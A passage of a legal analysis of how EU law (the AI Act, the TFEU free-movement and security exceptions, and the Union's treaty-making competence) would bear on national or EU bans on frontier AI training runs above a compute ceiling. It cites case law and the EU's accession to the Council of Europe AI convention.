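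The Commission would almost certainly object to a German ban as well. But the Italian case does little to weaken Germany's argument from Article 2(8), because the reported objections to the Italian bill mostly concerned systems on the market or in use, where the AI Act applies, and a detailed opinion does not bind the Court. The case does show that a government may prefer to back down before a court has to decide. Even after Italy changed the bill, Agrati thought the Commission might bring infringement proceedings.

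### Telling the Commission first

Italy had to send its bill to Brussels under Directive 2015/1535, which requires governments to notify draft technical regulations and wait three months before adopting them. If the Commission or another member state issues a detailed opinion, the wait is four months for rules on online services and six for rules on products. It is a year if the Commission finds that it has already proposed EU legislation on the same matter. A government may skip the wait if public safety urgently requires it, but only in serious and unforeseeable circumstances.

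Technical regulations include laws that prohibit the manufacture of a product or the use of an online service. A ban on training with the company's own chips fits this definition poorly, because a half-trained model is hardly a manufactured product. A ban on renting computing power for training fits much better, since cloud computing is a paid service that customers order and use at a distance. Germany should notify the whole law in any case, because the Frankfurt company could otherwise win on the missed notification alone, without any argument about the AI Act. In *CIA Security* (1996), the Court held that national courts may not apply an unnotified technical regulation against a company.

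### Freedom to rent chips and open data centres

A German company that trains on German chips for its own use can seldom rely on the free-movement rules, which generally do not cover situations confined to one member state. But a Dutch developer that wants to rent chips in Frankfurt can rely on the freedom to provide services, and a French company that wants to build a training centre there can rely on the freedom of establishment. The Court counts any rule that makes these freedoms less attractive to exercise as a restriction, even if Germany treats its own companies the same way. Germany must then show that the ban serves a legitimate public interest and is proportionate.

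Two older cases help Germany. In *Omega* (2004), the Court let the authorities in Bonn ban a laser game in which players pretended to kill each other, although a British company supplied it and other countries allowed it. A state may protect a fundamental value, in that case human dignity, even if other states protect it differently. *Groenveld* (1979) concerned a Dutch rule that stopped sausage manufacturers from processing horsemeat but let shops sell imported horsemeat products. The Court found no unlawful restriction on exports, because the rule applied equally to production for home and foreign buyers. A country can therefore ban the production of something while still allowing its sale.

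Germany would struggle most to show that a ban is suitable, because a developer could move its run to Poland and the resulting model would be no less dangerous to people in Germany. The Court also expects a state to pursue its aim consistently, and the developer would object that Germany forbids the training but admits the finished model. Germany could not remove this inconsistency by banning sales of models trained above the ceiling, because the AI Act plainly governs their release. It would have to justify the ban by dangers tied to the place of training, such as the theft of a model from a German data centre or a model's escape during testing. These dangers are real, but stricter security rules might reduce them while restricting developers less, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be hard to defend as necessary.

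### Asking for an exception under Article 114

If the AI Act does pre-empt the ban, Germany could still ask the Commission for permission to be stricter. Article 114(4) TFEU lets a state keep national rules it already had when the Union harmonised the field, for reasons that include public security and the protection of human life. Germany had no training ceiling in 2024, so it could not rely on Article 114(4).

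Article 114(5) covers new national rules, on much narrower grounds. The state must present new scientific evidence relating to the protection of the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that state and have arisen after the Union acted. A fear that superintelligence could kill everyone is not about the environment in the ordinary sense and is not specific to Germany. A shortage of electricity or cooling water around Frankfurt would come closer to meeting these conditions, but it would justify a limit on data centres' consumption regardless of what they compute.

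Austria's experience is discouraging for a member state that wants to act alone. The province of Upper Austria wanted to ban genetically modified organisms from its territory, arguing that its many small and organic farms made it a special case. The Commission refused permission in 2003, and the Court upheld the refusal in 2007 because Austria had not shown a problem specific to the province.

The Commission has six months to decide whether to approve a national measure, which it can extend to a year in complex cases that pose no danger to human health. If it misses the deadline, the state may go ahead. The Commission must reject a measure that discriminates arbitrarily, disguises a restriction on trade or obstructs the internal market. If it approves a stricter national rule, it must consider whether to propose a change for the whole Union. A state with a specific public-health problem can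 also ask the Commission to consider new EU measures. The Commission and other governments can take a state that abuses the procedure directly to the Court.

Article 114(10) provides for safeguard clauses that let states take provisional measures. But the AI Act's safeguards concern AI systems, and its Article 88 lets only the Commission enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Germany would therefore do better to argue that it needs no permission.

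### If the state relies on national security

Germany might present the ban as a national-security measure, because the EU Treaties leave national security to each member state. The AI Act's security exclusion would not help much, because it covers models for military and security purposes, not commercial models that a government considers dangerous. Germany would have to argue that no EU act can deprive it of the means to protect itself. If the Court agreed, the AI Act could not pre-empt the ban and Germany would not need an exception under Article 114. Free-movement law also allows member states to treat foreign companies differently for reasons of public security, so Germany could, for example, restrict only developers controlled by a hostile government.

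Judges would still ask whether the threat was real and whether the ban addressed it. A ban on training runs of 10^26 FLOP, backed by intelligence assessments, is much easier to defend as security policy than a limit low enough to stop a software company's $700,000 run.

Italy used the security exception more cautiously. Article 6 of the law published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale exempts the AI work of the intelligence services and the armed forces, along with some cybersecurity and police work, but does not restrict companies on security grounds. The Commission seems willing to accept some national preferences on those grounds. According to Hogan Lovells, Italy wanted to keep "critical data" in domestic data centres, and the Commission suggested limiting that data to matters of national security.

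### Moving the run to Poland

A developer could easily avoid a purely German ban if its run was not much above the ceiling. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 rented H100 chips about 12 days. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) is about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, and the developer could send it to Poland in 13 hours over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The engineers could stay in Germany and control the run remotely. The developer could also move a run halfway through. For a model with 670 billion parameters, a saved copy that includes what the computers need to resume training is roughly 8 terabytes and takes under two hours to send.

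The Frankfurt run is harder to move. The company would have to find 20,000 free chips for 58 days and might still owe rent on the old ones. If it owned its cluster, it would also need a new building with enough electricity. A national ban would therefore hinder the largest runs more than those just above the ceiling, at least until companies planned their next data centres, which they would put in another country.

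Forbidding German companies to train abroad would not stop a Polish competitor from training. Germany could also persuade neighbouring governments to pass the same law, though each law would face the same legal challenges.

A national ban could strengthen the case for an EU ban under Article 114 even if it stopped little training, because it would create a difference between national laws, which the case now lacks.

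## What the national-security and defence exclusions cover

A government might cite national security to carry out a large training run that the EU has banned. This threatens a treaty against frontier training more than the opposite case, in which a country such as Germany cites national security to forbid a run that EU law allows. Suppose the French defence ministry wants to train a general-purpose model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the example treaty. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would finish the run in 116 days. Whether an EU ban could stop it would depend on whose chips and engineers the ministry used and which of several security rules it invoked.

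### Four separate rules

Politicians often speak of a national-security exemption as if EU law had only one. It has four kinds, with different effects and limits.

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which concerns competence, requires the Union to respect its members' essential functions, such as defending their territory, and provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". It does not list exempt activities or set out a procedure for claiming an exemption, so the Court of Justice has had to work out what the article protects.

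The Court developed another rule itself, in a case about conscription. Alexander Dory, a young German, objected to military service because only men had to do it. EU equal-treatment law already applied to jobs in the armed forces, and a judgment of 2000 had obliged Germany to open armed posts to women. Dory argued that conscripting only men was now inconsistent. The Court of Justice (2003) replied that Community law does not govern member states' "choices of military organisation for the defence of their territory", and that delays to young men's careers were an inevitable consequence of such a choice. But it also said that military measures do not fall entirely outside Community law merely because they serve defence. Because *Dory* was about who serves in the army, a government would have to persuade the Court to extend the rule to what the army builds.

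Articles 346 to 348 TFEU are exceptions within EU law, so a state that relies on them accepts that EU law would otherwise apply and has to justify departing from it. Under Article 346(1)(a), no state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France could cite this if the Commission asked for the training code and data that the example treaty makes governments report. But the Court does not accept every plea of secrecy. In December 2009 it ruled against six states, including Germany and Italy, that had imported military equipment without paying customs duty, partly to avoid revealing details of the shipments. The Court pointed out that customs officials have a duty of confidentiality. Similarly, a plea of secrecy would be weaker against security-cleared Commission staff than against inspectors from China.

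Article 346(1)(b) lets a state protect its essential security interests in the production of and trade in arms, munitions and war material. It covers only products on a list the Council drew up in 1958, and the state's measures must not harm competition in products without a specifically military purpose. In *InsTiimi* (2012), the Finnish army had bought a turntable for electromagnetic measurements without an EU-wide tender. The Court held that military use did not exempt equipment with largely similar civilian uses from the tender rules unless the equipment had been specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes. A model built to guide missiles might pass that test, but a general-purpose model would probably fail it, as would H100 chips, which companies buy mainly for civilian work.

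Article 347 covers war, serious unrest, the threat of war, and measures that a state takes to carry out obligations it has accepted "for the purpose of maintaining peace and international security". A government that had signed the example treaty could cite the last of these to defend a national ban against the objection that the AI Act pre-empts it. The Court reserves the article for wholly exceptional situations, so the government would have to show that preventing superintelligence is one. If a state abuses either exception, Article 348 allows the Commission or another government to take it directly to the Court, which then rules in private.

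The remaining rules are exclusions that legislators write into particular EU acts. For example, the firearms directive does not apply to weapons that the armed forces, the police or public authorities acquire or possess under national law. That exclusion depends on who holds the weapon, whereas the AI Act's depends on the system's purpose. The exclusion that decided the passenger-data case also depended on purpose. The Parliament and the Council can change such exclusions in a later law, but changing Article 4(2) or Article 346 would require revising the EU Treaties.

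### How the Court narrowed Article 4(2)

In *Privacy International* (C-623/17), decided on 6 October 2020, the Court held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security. British ministers had ordered telephone and internet companies to hand bulk data about their customers' communications to the intelligence agencies. The United Kingdom and several other governments argued that Article 4(2) put this outside EU law. The Court rejected that argument because the EU's privacy directive for electronic communications regulates what companies do with their customers' data, including handing it to an intelligence agency. The directive would not have applied if the agencies had intercepted the data themselves and imposed no duties on the companies.

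On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), the Court applied this distinction to French and Belgian rules that made companies store communications data. It also defined national security as covering the prevention and punishment of acts that could gravely destabilise a country's "fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures", particularly acts such as terrorism that directly threaten the population or the state. Such threats are more serious than the general risk of crime and disorder, which belongs to public security. If a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, it may order companies to store everyone's data for a limited time. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order.

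The definition is broad enough to include a dangerous AI system, since a model that could disable a country's electricity supply would directly threaten its population. The Union can still regulate companies involved in a subject vital to national security, although a government would conclude that such models are its sole responsibility. The Court's own example of a national-security threat is terrorism, on which the Union has legislated extensively. A 2021 regulation based on Article 114 requires websites to remove terrorist content within an hour of receiving an order.

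Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends beyond telephone companies. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025), who discuss predictive tools from companies such as Palantir, find the reach of EU law in this area unclear. The two judgments of 2020 concerned companies that the state had compelled to act, whereas a contractor agrees to build something for the state and usually has no customers whose rights the EU law in question protects.

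The case of B.K., a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army, shows how EU law can apply inside the armed forces. B.K. spent seven days a month on continuous guard duty at his barracks. The defence ministry counted eight hours of each day as work and paid only an allowance of 20 per cent of basic salary for the rest, so he claimed overtime. Germany, Spain and France took part in the case alongside Slovenia (Van der Jeught 2022, *The EU directive on working time and the military*).

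The governments won a good deal, though not a complete exemption. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-742/19 Ministrstvo za obramo* (2021) explains that Article 4(2) does not put soldiers' working hours entirely outside EU law, but that EU law must not hinder the armed forces in performing their essential functions. Administration, maintenance, repair and health services can usually follow the EU working-time directive in peacetime. FRA's *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* (2021), a page of the EU's fundamental-rights agency, gives the four situations in which the directive does not apply:

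- initial or operational training and actual military operations
- work so particular that soldiers cannot do it in rotating shifts
- exceptional events that require measures to protect the whole community
- work for which the directive's rules would inevitably harm actual operations

These limits suit a law about working hours, which leaves an army free to choose its missions and weapons. But a ceiling on training would remove a capability. If the French army wanted a large model to plan its defence against another country's AI-assisted attacks, the EU could hardly deny that the ceiling hindered that defence.

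### Resistance from the Conseil d'État

After *La Quadrature du Net*, the French government asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to rule that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Conseil refused on 21 April 2021, saying that reviewing the Court in that way was not its role. Germany's Constitutional Court had conducted such a review a year earlier, in the bond-buying case.

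Because the French Constitution remains the supreme law in France, the Conseil also reserved a different power, to refuse to apply an EU rule if EU law would deprive a constitutional requirement of effective protection and offered no equivalent protection. These requirements include protecting the nation's fundamental interests and fighting terrorism.

In practice, the Conseil did not have to set any EU law aside. It accepted the storage of connection data for a year because France faced a serious terrorist threat, but it told the government to reassess that threat regularly and gave it six months to tighten the supervision of its intelligence services. It also let investigators of serious crime use data that companies had stored for national security. The Court of Justice ruled out that use a year later, in an Irish case. Belgium's Constitutional Court read the 2020 judgment quite differently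 and annulled the Belgian storage law one day after the French decision.

Groussot and Petursson (2024) describe a continuing dispute over whether national courts or the Court of Justice control the meaning of national security. A French court would have even stronger reasons to resist the Court of Justice over a military training run than it had over telephone records, because French constitutional law also protects the government's free use of the armed forces. In December 2021, when a gendarme claimed shorter hours under the working-time directive, the Conseil avoided a similar conflict by finding that the gendarmerie's hours already complied. If the EU set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and the army wanted to train with 10^25, the Conseil could not find that the army complied.

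### What Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes

Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect the member states' national-security competences, whatever type of entity a state has entrusted with the task. The Act also excludes AI systems if, and to the extent that, they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it covers private contractors as well as army units.

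The Commission's 2021 draft would have excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. ECNL (2022), a legal organisation that works with civil-society groups, asked whether that covered peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism. The final text adds defence and national security purposes, so the exclusion probably covers most armed missions. Whether it covers civilian crisis work by a defence ministry still depends on how broadly one reads "defence".

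The word "exclusively" in the article limits the exclusion. The first sentence of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* omits that word, but the article prevails over the recital, and the rest of the recital covers the treatment of systems with mixed purposes.

| Purpose of the system | Does the AI Act apply? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Only military, defence or national security | No, even if a private company supplies it | Nobody |
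| One of those purposes and also a civilian or police purpose | Yes, but not to the military or security use | The provider |
| Military at first, then civilian, humanitarian or police | Yes, once the other use begins | Whoever uses it for the other purpose, unless it already complies |
| Civilian or police at first, then military | Not to the military use | The provider, for the original product |

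A company that sells the same intelligence software to an army and a police force must therefore comply with the Act, although the army may use the software without complying. The Commission wants the exclusions read narrowly. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's guidance states that they must not undermine the protection the Act provides.

These rules make sense for products, but they would not work for a training ban. If an army passes a surveillance system to the border police, the police can test it, document it and switch it off if it fails. But by the time a defence ministry hands its 10^25 FLOP model to a civilian agency, the prohibited run is over, and applying the Act from that moment does not undo it. An inspector also cannot establish during training that a model will serve exclusively military purposes, because a general-purpose model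 has many possible uses and the developer can choose a new one after the run.

### Whether the exclusion covers models in training

The specific exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems, but neither it nor recital 24 mentions models. The research exclusions in Article 2(6) and Article 2(8) mention both, so the legislature distinguished systems from models within the same article. The Article 2(3) exclusion also applies only to releasing systems, putting them into service and using them, whereas the 2021 draft excluded systems "developed" for military purposes. Read literally, Article 2(3) does not exempt the training of a general-purpose model for an army.

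This rarely matters now, because Article 2(8) already leaves training before release outside the Act. But if the Parliament and the Council added a ceiling on training to the Act and limited Article 2(8) without changing Article 2(3), the ceiling would on its face apply to the French defence ministry.

France would have three answers. The general reservation at the start of Article 2(3) does not mention systems or models, so it protects the state's competences whatever the technology. A judge would also find it strange if the Act exempted a targeting system but regulated the model inside it. And no act, however it is worded, can extend the Union's powers beyond what Article 4(2) allows. These answers are convincing when the army itself trains the model, but less so when a company trains a model and then offers it to several customers, one of them an army. The company is placing a model on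 the market, and a duty to document that model hardly affects France's ability to defend itself.

It is therefore unclear whether the present text excludes a company that trains a model only for the ministry. The exclusion for systems probably covers the finished product but does not mention the model, while the general reservation covers entities entrusted with national-security tasks. France would argue that its contract entrusts the company with such a task. The Commission would argue that supplying equipment is not a state function, just as selling boots to the army is not defending the territory.

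### Whether the exclusion contradicts the case law

In a 2024 post, *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with the Court's earlier rulings. She reads *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, so EU law applies to measures that impose obligations on private companies in a field it governs. In her view, the AI Act fails to make this distinction because it exempts activities regardless of who performs them. She adds that the Court's case law is part of the Union's primary law and so overrides the AI Act.

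A government would reply that the Court was interpreting only the privacy directive, which lets states restrict the confidentiality of communications for national-security reasons under certain conditions. The Court reasoned that those conditions would be pointless if every such restriction fell outside the directive. The AI Act contains no comparable clause. The Court also contrasted the privacy directive with the older data-protection directive, whose general security exclusion decided the passenger-data case. In 2021, member states sought nearly the same wording as Article 2(3) for a planned privacy regulation that never became law.

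The government's reply is stronger on this point because Article 4(2) limits what the Union may regulate but does not oblige it to regulate everything up to that limit. If the Parliament and the Council may decline to pass an AI law at all, they may presumably pass one that leaves out military contractors. Vogiatzoglou's stronger argument is that other EU law continues to apply. A contractor that trains a security system on personal data from an internet provider may still have to follow EU data-protection law and the Charter, even if the AI Act does not apply.

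If the legislature chooses how broad an exclusion is, as the government argues, it can also choose a narrow one. In a dispute over a training ban, France could not then cite Article 2(3) as proof that EU law must always exempt contractors. It would have to show that Article 4(2) itself requires the exemption, which *Privacy International* makes difficult.

### A government's label on a company's run

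Suppose the Parliament and the Council ban training above 10^24 FLOP while a French company is training a larger model for sale, and the French government declares the run vital to national security. The declaration would almost certainly not exempt the run, because the company's activity is still commercial. In April 2020 the Court ruled against Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had refused to take in asylum seekers and cited their responsibility for law and order and internal security. The Court required them to prove that they needed to depart from EU law in the particular case. Wanting to depend less on American models is industrial policy, so France would need evidence of a specific threat to justify an exemption.

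The question is much harder if the ministry commissions the model from a company, which trains it on its own chips, and only the army will use it. The Union's lawyers would argue that the ban, like the privacy directive, is addressed to a company. They could add that internal-market law already applies to arms makers. Two directives of 2009 regulate how governments buy defence equipment and how companies send it between member states, and a government that wants to depart from them has to rely on an exception such as Article 346. If the Union may regulate how a company sells and ships a missile, it may in principle also regulate the company's work on a military model.

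France would reply that those directives govern how an army obtains its equipment and leave it free to decide what it needs. The training ban would deny the army the equipment altogether, and it would have much the same effect on the army whether it was addressed to the army itself or to its only capable supplier. In *Privacy International*, by contrast, the agencies could still use more limited methods. France could also cite the soldiers' case, in which the Court said that EU law must not hinder the essential functions of the armed forces.

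The Union probably still has the stronger case if the law clearly covers contractors and the army can train models in its own facilities. But few European armies could do so. A large state can hire engineers and buy a cluster, while a small one depends on companies for almost everything. A rule that forbids only contractors from training models would therefore let France build military models but prevent Estonia from doing so. Estonia would then have a stronger argument than France that the ban hinders its defence, and the Court might have to exempt states with no alternative.

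Member states might reject such a law before any court could review it. In 2023 the Commission proposed a power to make ammunition producers prioritise certain orders. Member states removed it during negotiations, even though Ukraine urgently needed the shells. A power to forbid a defence contractor's project would intrude further on the same companies.

### Training by the state's own forces

If soldiers or civil servants train the model on the ministry's own chips, the Union's position is much weaker. The best argument for applying the ban to this training is that a model that escaped from a French military data centre would threaten Belgium as much as France, and Article 4(2) requires the Union to respect Belgium's security too. The soldiers' case also shows that an army is not automatically exempt from a general law.

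The argument fails for two reasons. Under the soldiers' case, EU law applies to the armed forces only where it does not interfere with defence, and a ceiling on military models is meant to interfere. The Union would also need a power to impose the ceiling, and Article 114 does not cover an army that competes in no market. Even the Euratom Treaty, which gives the Union unusually strong powers over nuclear material, does not cover military uses. An exclusion for the state's own forces would therefore only confirm an existing limit.

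A defence ministry would find it harder to claim this protection if it relied on companies for part of the work. Suppose the French ministry rents the chips from a commercial data centre in Finland. An EU rule could forbid the owner to host runs above the ceiling, and *Privacy International* suggests that the French army's involvement would not exempt the owner. France would answer that the rule indirectly hinders its defence, but it would have to explain why it could not use its own building. The ministry might also put a company's engineers on its own payroll for the 116 days, after which they would take what they had learned back to the company. A law could discourage this if its application depended on who controls the chips and who may use the resulting model, regardless of who pays the engineers.

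The Union could base its exclusion on the firearms directive, exempting training that the armed forces or intelligence services carry out themselves in facilities under their control. This would cover fewer training runs than the AI Act's exclusion, which applies "regardless of the type of entity". The exclusion should not extend to the police, whose work EU law already regulates, or to a research ministry that trains a model for hospitals, even if the ministry calls the model strategic. It should also end if the state gives the model to anyone else. The Union could then forbid companies to sell, host or further train that model, even though it could not have stopped the original run.

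The example treaty has no exemption for governments, so an exclusion of this kind would still leave part of it unimplemented. EU law could not fill that gap, but France could, because Article 4(2) makes France responsible for its own security and does not prevent it from promising other countries that its army will respect the ceiling.

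## Whether the EU alone may sign the treaty

Once the Union has adopted common rules on a subject, only the Union can conclude treaties that affect those rules. France, for example, can promise other countries that its army will respect a ceiling on training, but it may no longer have the right to make the same promise about the French company Mistral. Where the Union lacks this exclusive competence, it may still join a treaty on its own if every obligation in the treaty falls within its powers. The example treaty would probably meet neither condition today, but a new EU law on training and an exemption for security would allow the Union to sign alone.

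### How internal rules create external power

The doctrine comes from a dispute over ERTA, an agreement on the work of crews in international road transport. Five of the six states then in the European Economic Community signed it in Geneva in January 1962. Too few countries ratified it, and talks on a revised text resumed in 1967, as the Court of Justice's *Judgment of 31. 3. 1971* (1971) recounts. In 1969 the Community adopted its own regulation on driving and rest times. When ministers agreed in 1970 on the position their governments would take in the talks, the Commission sued, because it thought the Community should negotiate instead.

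The Community's founding treaty gave it no express power to conclude transport agreements, but the Court held that the power could arise from internal legislation. Once the Community adopts common rules, its member states may no longer accept, alone or together, obligations towards other countries that affect those rules. The Commission still lost the case, because the talks had begun years before the regulation and changing negotiators might have wrecked them.

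Through the Lisbon Treaty, governments wrote this case law into two articles of the TFEU. Article 216(1) determines whether the Union may conclude a treaty at all. It may do so if:

- the EU Treaties provide for the agreement
- the agreement is necessary to achieve one of their objectives within the Union's policies
- a binding EU act provides for the agreement
- the agreement is likely to affect common rules or alter their scope

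Under Article 3(2), the Union alone may conclude an agreement if a legislative act provides for it, if the Union needs it to exercise an internal power, or if it "may affect common rules or alter their scope". An effect on common rules therefore gives the Union the power to conclude an agreement and makes that power exclusive.

If the Union's power to conclude an agreement rests only on the agreement being necessary for an EU objective, the Union and its member states may share that power. The Council can then decide that the Union will act alone. In a 2017 case about the convention on international rail transport, Germany objected to the Union taking a position on subjects where it had no internal rules. The Court rejected the objection, so a gap in EU legislation does not by itself prevent the Union from joining a treaty.

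### When EU rules largely cover an area

The Court developed the usual test for exclusivity in Opinion 2/91, on an International Labour Organization convention about chemicals at work. EU directives already covered the labelling of dangerous chemicals "to a large extent", so member states could not accept the convention's labelling duties on their own, even though those duties did not contradict the directives. On general worker safety, both the directives and the convention set only minimum standards. A state could follow whichever was stricter without breaking the other, so member states kept their power to make commitments in that area.

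In 2014 the Court applied the test to a planned convention on broadcasters' rights (C-114/12). The negotiations were to take place in the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU but includes all its members. The EU's ministers and the national governments had jointly authorised the talks. The Court annulled that decision because EU directives already covered the area to a large extent. It did not matter that the rules were spread over several directives, or that the convention might deal with some points they left open. The Court also considers how EU rules are likely to develop, but anyone claiming exclusivity must support it with a detailed comparison of the treaty and EU law.

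Opinion 3/15 (2017) concerned the Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to produce books in formats that blind people can read. The EU's copyright directive let member states choose whether to allow such copies without the author's permission, but the treaty required them to do so. Several governments argued that this choice preserved their power to sign. The Court disagreed because EU law limited that choice, and it found that the EU had exclusive competence.

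Three months later, in its opinion on a trade agreement with Singapore, the Court limited the test by holding that "common rules" are rules the Union has adopted under its powers, not provisions of the EU Treaties themselves. The Treaty articles on free movement and research therefore do not count when the Court assesses how much of an area EU law covers.

### The steps of Article 218

Under Article 218 TFEU, the Commission recommends opening talks, or the Union's foreign-policy chief does if the treaty is exclusively or mainly about foreign and security policy. The Council authorises the talks, names the negotiator and may appoint a committee of national officials whom the negotiator must consult. Once the text has been negotiated, the Council authorises its signature. The Council's later decision to conclude the treaty is the EU's internal approval for ratification.

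Parliament must consent before the EU concludes the treaty if the treaty creates its own institutions, has important consequences for the budget, or covers a field where Parliament legislates jointly with the Council. The example treaty would probably meet all three conditions. Parliament would be left without a vote only if the Council could base its decision on foreign policy alone. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, but it must be unanimous if the treaty covers a field where internal EU acts also require unanimity.

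Article 218(7) would help the Union handle changes to the treaty's thresholds. If a treaty has a simplified procedure for amendments, the Council may authorise the negotiator in advance to approve them for the Union, and may attach conditions. The Council could, for example, let the Commission accept any cut in the ceiling down to 10^23 FLOP, which would fit the thirty-day period far better than a new Council vote on each cut.

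Before the Union concludes a treaty, any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask the Court for an opinion under Article 218(11) on whether the Union has the competence to conclude it alone. The opinion on the Singapore agreement took 22 months, which is very long for a treaty meant to stop an imminent danger. The Council may conclude the treaty while the request is pending, and the Court then gives no opinion. An opponent could still sue to annul the Council's decision, but the Union would remain bound towards the other Parties until it withdrew. For a treaty with the United States and China, it would be safer to ask the Court as soon as negotiators had settled the main obligations.

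### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Union has followed these steps for one binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) began the process in August 2022, and the Council of the EU authorised the negotiations that November. The Commission represented the Union in the talks, which also included non-members of the Council of Europe such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

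The convention's Parties must ensure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties cover public authorities and companies that act for them, while each Party may apply the same duties to other companies or regulate them by different means. A Party must also assess whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium, but it does not have to impose one. The convention does not cover defence or national security, though governments' national security work must still comply with international human-rights law and respect democratic institutions. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

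The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024), dated 26 June, called for the EU alone to join. The Commission argued that the convention covered the same people and activities as the AI Act, with the same exemptions for research, national security and defence. It reasoned that joining could therefore affect common rules, which gave the EU exclusive competence. Bertuzzi (2024) reported on 8 July that many governments were clashing with the Commission over who could sign, and that most did not expect the EU to be ready for the opening ceremony in September.

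The Council of the European Union approved the signature eight days before the ceremony. It accepted the claim of exclusive competence but rewrote the justification. Its *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) states that the convention and the AI Act coincide "to a large extent", a weaker claim that is also closer to the Court's test. The Council also added recitals on national security, voting and future treaties, all absent from the Commission's proposal.

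The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records that twenty-four governments voted for the decision and three abstained, but it does not name the three. In an attached statement, Portugal argued that the EU and its member states share competence over matters the AI Act excludes. It also pointed out that the convention's security exclusion is incomplete, because security work must still respect international law and democratic processes. This is a real weakness in the claim that the EU's competence is exclusive, since even a modest duty on intelligence services falls in a field that the member states never gave to the Union.

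The Commission and the Council even disagreed about the signing itself. Article 2 of the decision instructed the Commission to ensure the signature. The Commission replied that an April 2024 judgment (C-551/21) had already made this its prerogative, except in foreign and security policy, so the Council had no right to set rules for it.

The Commission signed the convention for the EU in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, when the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and others also signed. In June 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) started the final stage. Two committees recommended consent on 2 February 2026 in the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion* (2026). The full Parliament consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council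 of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Council of the EU adopted Decision 2026/1080 on 21 April, and the Union ratified the convention in Chișinău on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

The process took three years and nine months from the first recommendation, and the convention was still not in force four months later. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), citing the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, reported in September that the EU was the only signatory to have ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, and it has kept its 27 member states from joining the convention, so all three must come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members. A training treaty with a similar rule could take effect sooner if EU states were allowed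 to ratify too.

### The conditions in Decision 2026/1080

In recital 5 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 of 21 April 2026* (2026), the ministers repeated the claim of exclusive competence and said that only the Union should therefore join. Besides the AI Act, they listed EU laws on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and product liability. The list follows the broadcasting judgment, which allows several laws together to cover an area. Treaties that the Union concludes also bind its member states under Article 216(2) TFEU, so France will have to respect the convention through EU law without having signed it.

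The Council was much more cautious about security. The Commission represents the Union in the Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body, but under recital 4 it "should refrain from discussing or taking any position" on AI activities that protect national security. No member state has its own seat there, so if another government asks how the French intelligence services meet the convention's remaining duties, nobody can answer for France. This gap matters little in a convention that mostly leaves security out, but under the example treaty the Union would have to stay silent on the hardest question, whether an army is training above the ceiling.

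The Union also wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. The Parties must agree on voting rules by consensus within a year after the convention takes effect, so a single government could block this. If the Union fails to get the votes, recital 6 calls on the Commission to propose that member states join as well. Article 2(1) TFEU allows the Union to empower them to do so in a field of exclusive competence. They would gain seats and votes, but the Union would keep its exclusive competence, and they would have to follow its common position.

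France treated this fallback as a condition of its support. In its 2024 statement, it warned that if the Commission secured neither the votes nor the empowerment, France would consider the Union's interests badly defended and examine "all appropriate steps". The Commission refused to commit to the fallback. It promised to work for the 27 votes and, if that failed, to consider "other appropriate courses of action", but insisted on its right to decide what to propose.

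A recent judgment supported the Commission's position. In 2019 the Union joined the Geneva Act, a treaty on protected product names that falls under its exclusive competence. The Commission had proposed that the Union join alone, but the Council added permission for interested member states to join too. The Court annulled that addition in 2022 because only the Commission could propose it. Governments therefore cannot vote to join such a treaty alongside the Union without a Commission proposal, even if all 27 want to.

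Recital 8 limits the decision's value as a precedent. It requires the institutions to assess the division of competence for any later agreement, "including in the area of AI", in light of that agreement's features. Governments evidently did not want one human-rights convention to settle who would sign the next AI treaty. The recital adds little to the law, since the Court requires a detailed comparison anyway, but it makes it hard for the Commission to claim that the member states have already accepted that the EU alone may sign such treaties.

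The Court has not ruled on the claim that the EU's power is exclusive, and it has long held that the institutions' practice cannot change the powers in the EU Treaties. Decision 2026/1080 is therefore mainly evidence of what governments will accept politically. Twenty-four of them were willing to let the EU join an AI treaty without them, but that treaty required little of their companies and almost nothing of their armed forces.

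### Whether the example treaty affects EU rules

The Commission's argument for the convention relied on the convention closely matching the AI Act, including in what both exclude. The example treaty does not closely match the Act, because it mainly regulates training before release and binds defence ministries, both of which the Act leaves out.

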